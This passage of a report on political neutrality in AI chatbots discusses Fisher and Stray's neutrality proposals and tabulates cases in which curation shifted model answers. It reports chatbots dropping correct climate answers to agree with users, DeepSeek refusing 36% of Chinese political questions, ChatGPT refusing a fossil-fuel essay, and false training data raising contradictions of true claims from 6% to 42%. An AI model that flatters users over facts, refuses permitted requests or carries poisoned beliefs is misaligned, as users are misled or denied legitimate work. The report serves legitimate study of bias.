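For a question about a carbon tax, reasonable pluralism seems the best default, but uniform neutrality seems better when users ask for essays on opposite sides. Reflective neutrality is the least attractive option because chatbots in the UNESCO tests readily dropped correct climate answers to agree with a user.

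Fisher and colleagues also tested several models, and first had to decide which questions called for several viewpoints. They wanted direct answers to questions based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints on 69% of them. This is a fault only if these rights are not up for debate, as the researchers judged. Many people would agree, but that is a value judgment, and any test of neutrality depends on some.

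The claim that neutrality is impossible has limits. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that some forms of neutrality may be achievable for people who accept certain values, such as tolerance. The claim also doesn't imply that every slant is equally bad. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* agrees that developers can't remove political bias entirely but says they can reduce it. Snoswell is right that there is "no such thing as unbiased AI" when it comes to a chatbot's values as a whole, but a particular answer, such as one about the temperature record, can still be unbiased when judged by the evidence.

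A month before Fisher and colleagues' paper, Stray (2025) proposed a target that doesn't require a neutral point on the political spectrum, in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*. Researchers would ask people on each side whether an answer fairly included their view among others. Among the answers that both sides approved at equal rates, they would choose the one with the highest rate. This is an earlier form of the approval measure that Stray later developed with colleagues. He agrees that AI systems can't be free of values, and he bases his proposal on equal respect for people who disagree, not on the idea that their positions are equally good.

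Deciding which positions to include is difficult. Stray thinks it would be tiresome for a chatbot to hedge every answer about the shape of the Earth, but that it might present the best flat-earth arguments to a user who believes them, or to everyone if an important policy depended on the question. He hopes bad arguments would fail on their merits. The same reasoning could justify explaining the claim that global warming has stopped, provided the chatbot also explained why the measurements contradict it. But people who believe the claim might not approve of that answer, and a developer who kept revising it to win them over could end up with false balance. Equal approval is therefore a better target for answers about the carbon tax than for answers about the warming trend.

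It also lets a developer correct a slant on policy without matching documents. For example, Westwood and colleagues tested an instruction to take a neutral stance. The correction was light, but people saw less slant in the result.

### Comparing the cases

The cases with the most curation effort don't show the largest changes, as they would if heavier curation meant more bias. A few lines in Grok's system prompt moved most of its answers, while Musk's plan to rewrite the whole training set has had no known effect. The visibility of curation varies separately from both the effort involved and the size of the change. Snoswell notes that Musk's public statements make Grok's behavior easier to trace than that of chatbots whose makers say less. The measures of change in the table below differ too much to rank the cases, but the last column shows where evidence could settle whether a change was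 a correction.

| Case | Stage | Effort | Movement in answers | Visibility to users | Can the answer be checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching left and right in Dolma 3 (hypothetical) | Pretraining | Delete 1.7% of documents, or 44% of left-leaning ones | Untested | Low, unless the developer publishes the data | Facts yes, policy positions no |
| Chinese state news added to Llama 2 | End of pretraining | 6,400 articles | More pro-government in almost 80% of comparisons in Chinese | Low | Partly |
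| False climate claims added to Llama 2 | Fine-tuning | One set of false answers | Contradictions of true claims rose from 6% to 42% | Low, apart from shorter answers | Yes |
| Training only on true statements | Reward model | Four sets of true and false statements | Left-leaning statements scored higher in 11 of 12 setups; no chatbot tested | Low | Mostly not, because many statements concerned policy |
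| ChatGPT's fossil-fuel refusal | Probably fine-tuning | Unknown | Sometimes an essay, sometimes a refusal | High | The essay's facts yes, its position no |
| DeepSeek on Chinese politics | Fine-tuning, and probably the company's service | Unknown | Refused 36% of questions in Chinese, against at most 2.8% for non-Chinese models | High for refusals, low for omissions | Often |
| Grok's changed instructions | System prompt | A few lines | By July 11, 2025, over half of answers had moved right and about a third left | High, because xAI publishes the prompts | Some answers |
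| Musk's plan to rewrite the training data | Pretraining | The whole corpus | None known | Low | Claim by claim |
| US federal order | Purchasing rules that could affect any stage | Testing and paperwork for vendors | No published measurement | Rules public, vendors' documents often not | Facts yes, "ideological content" no |
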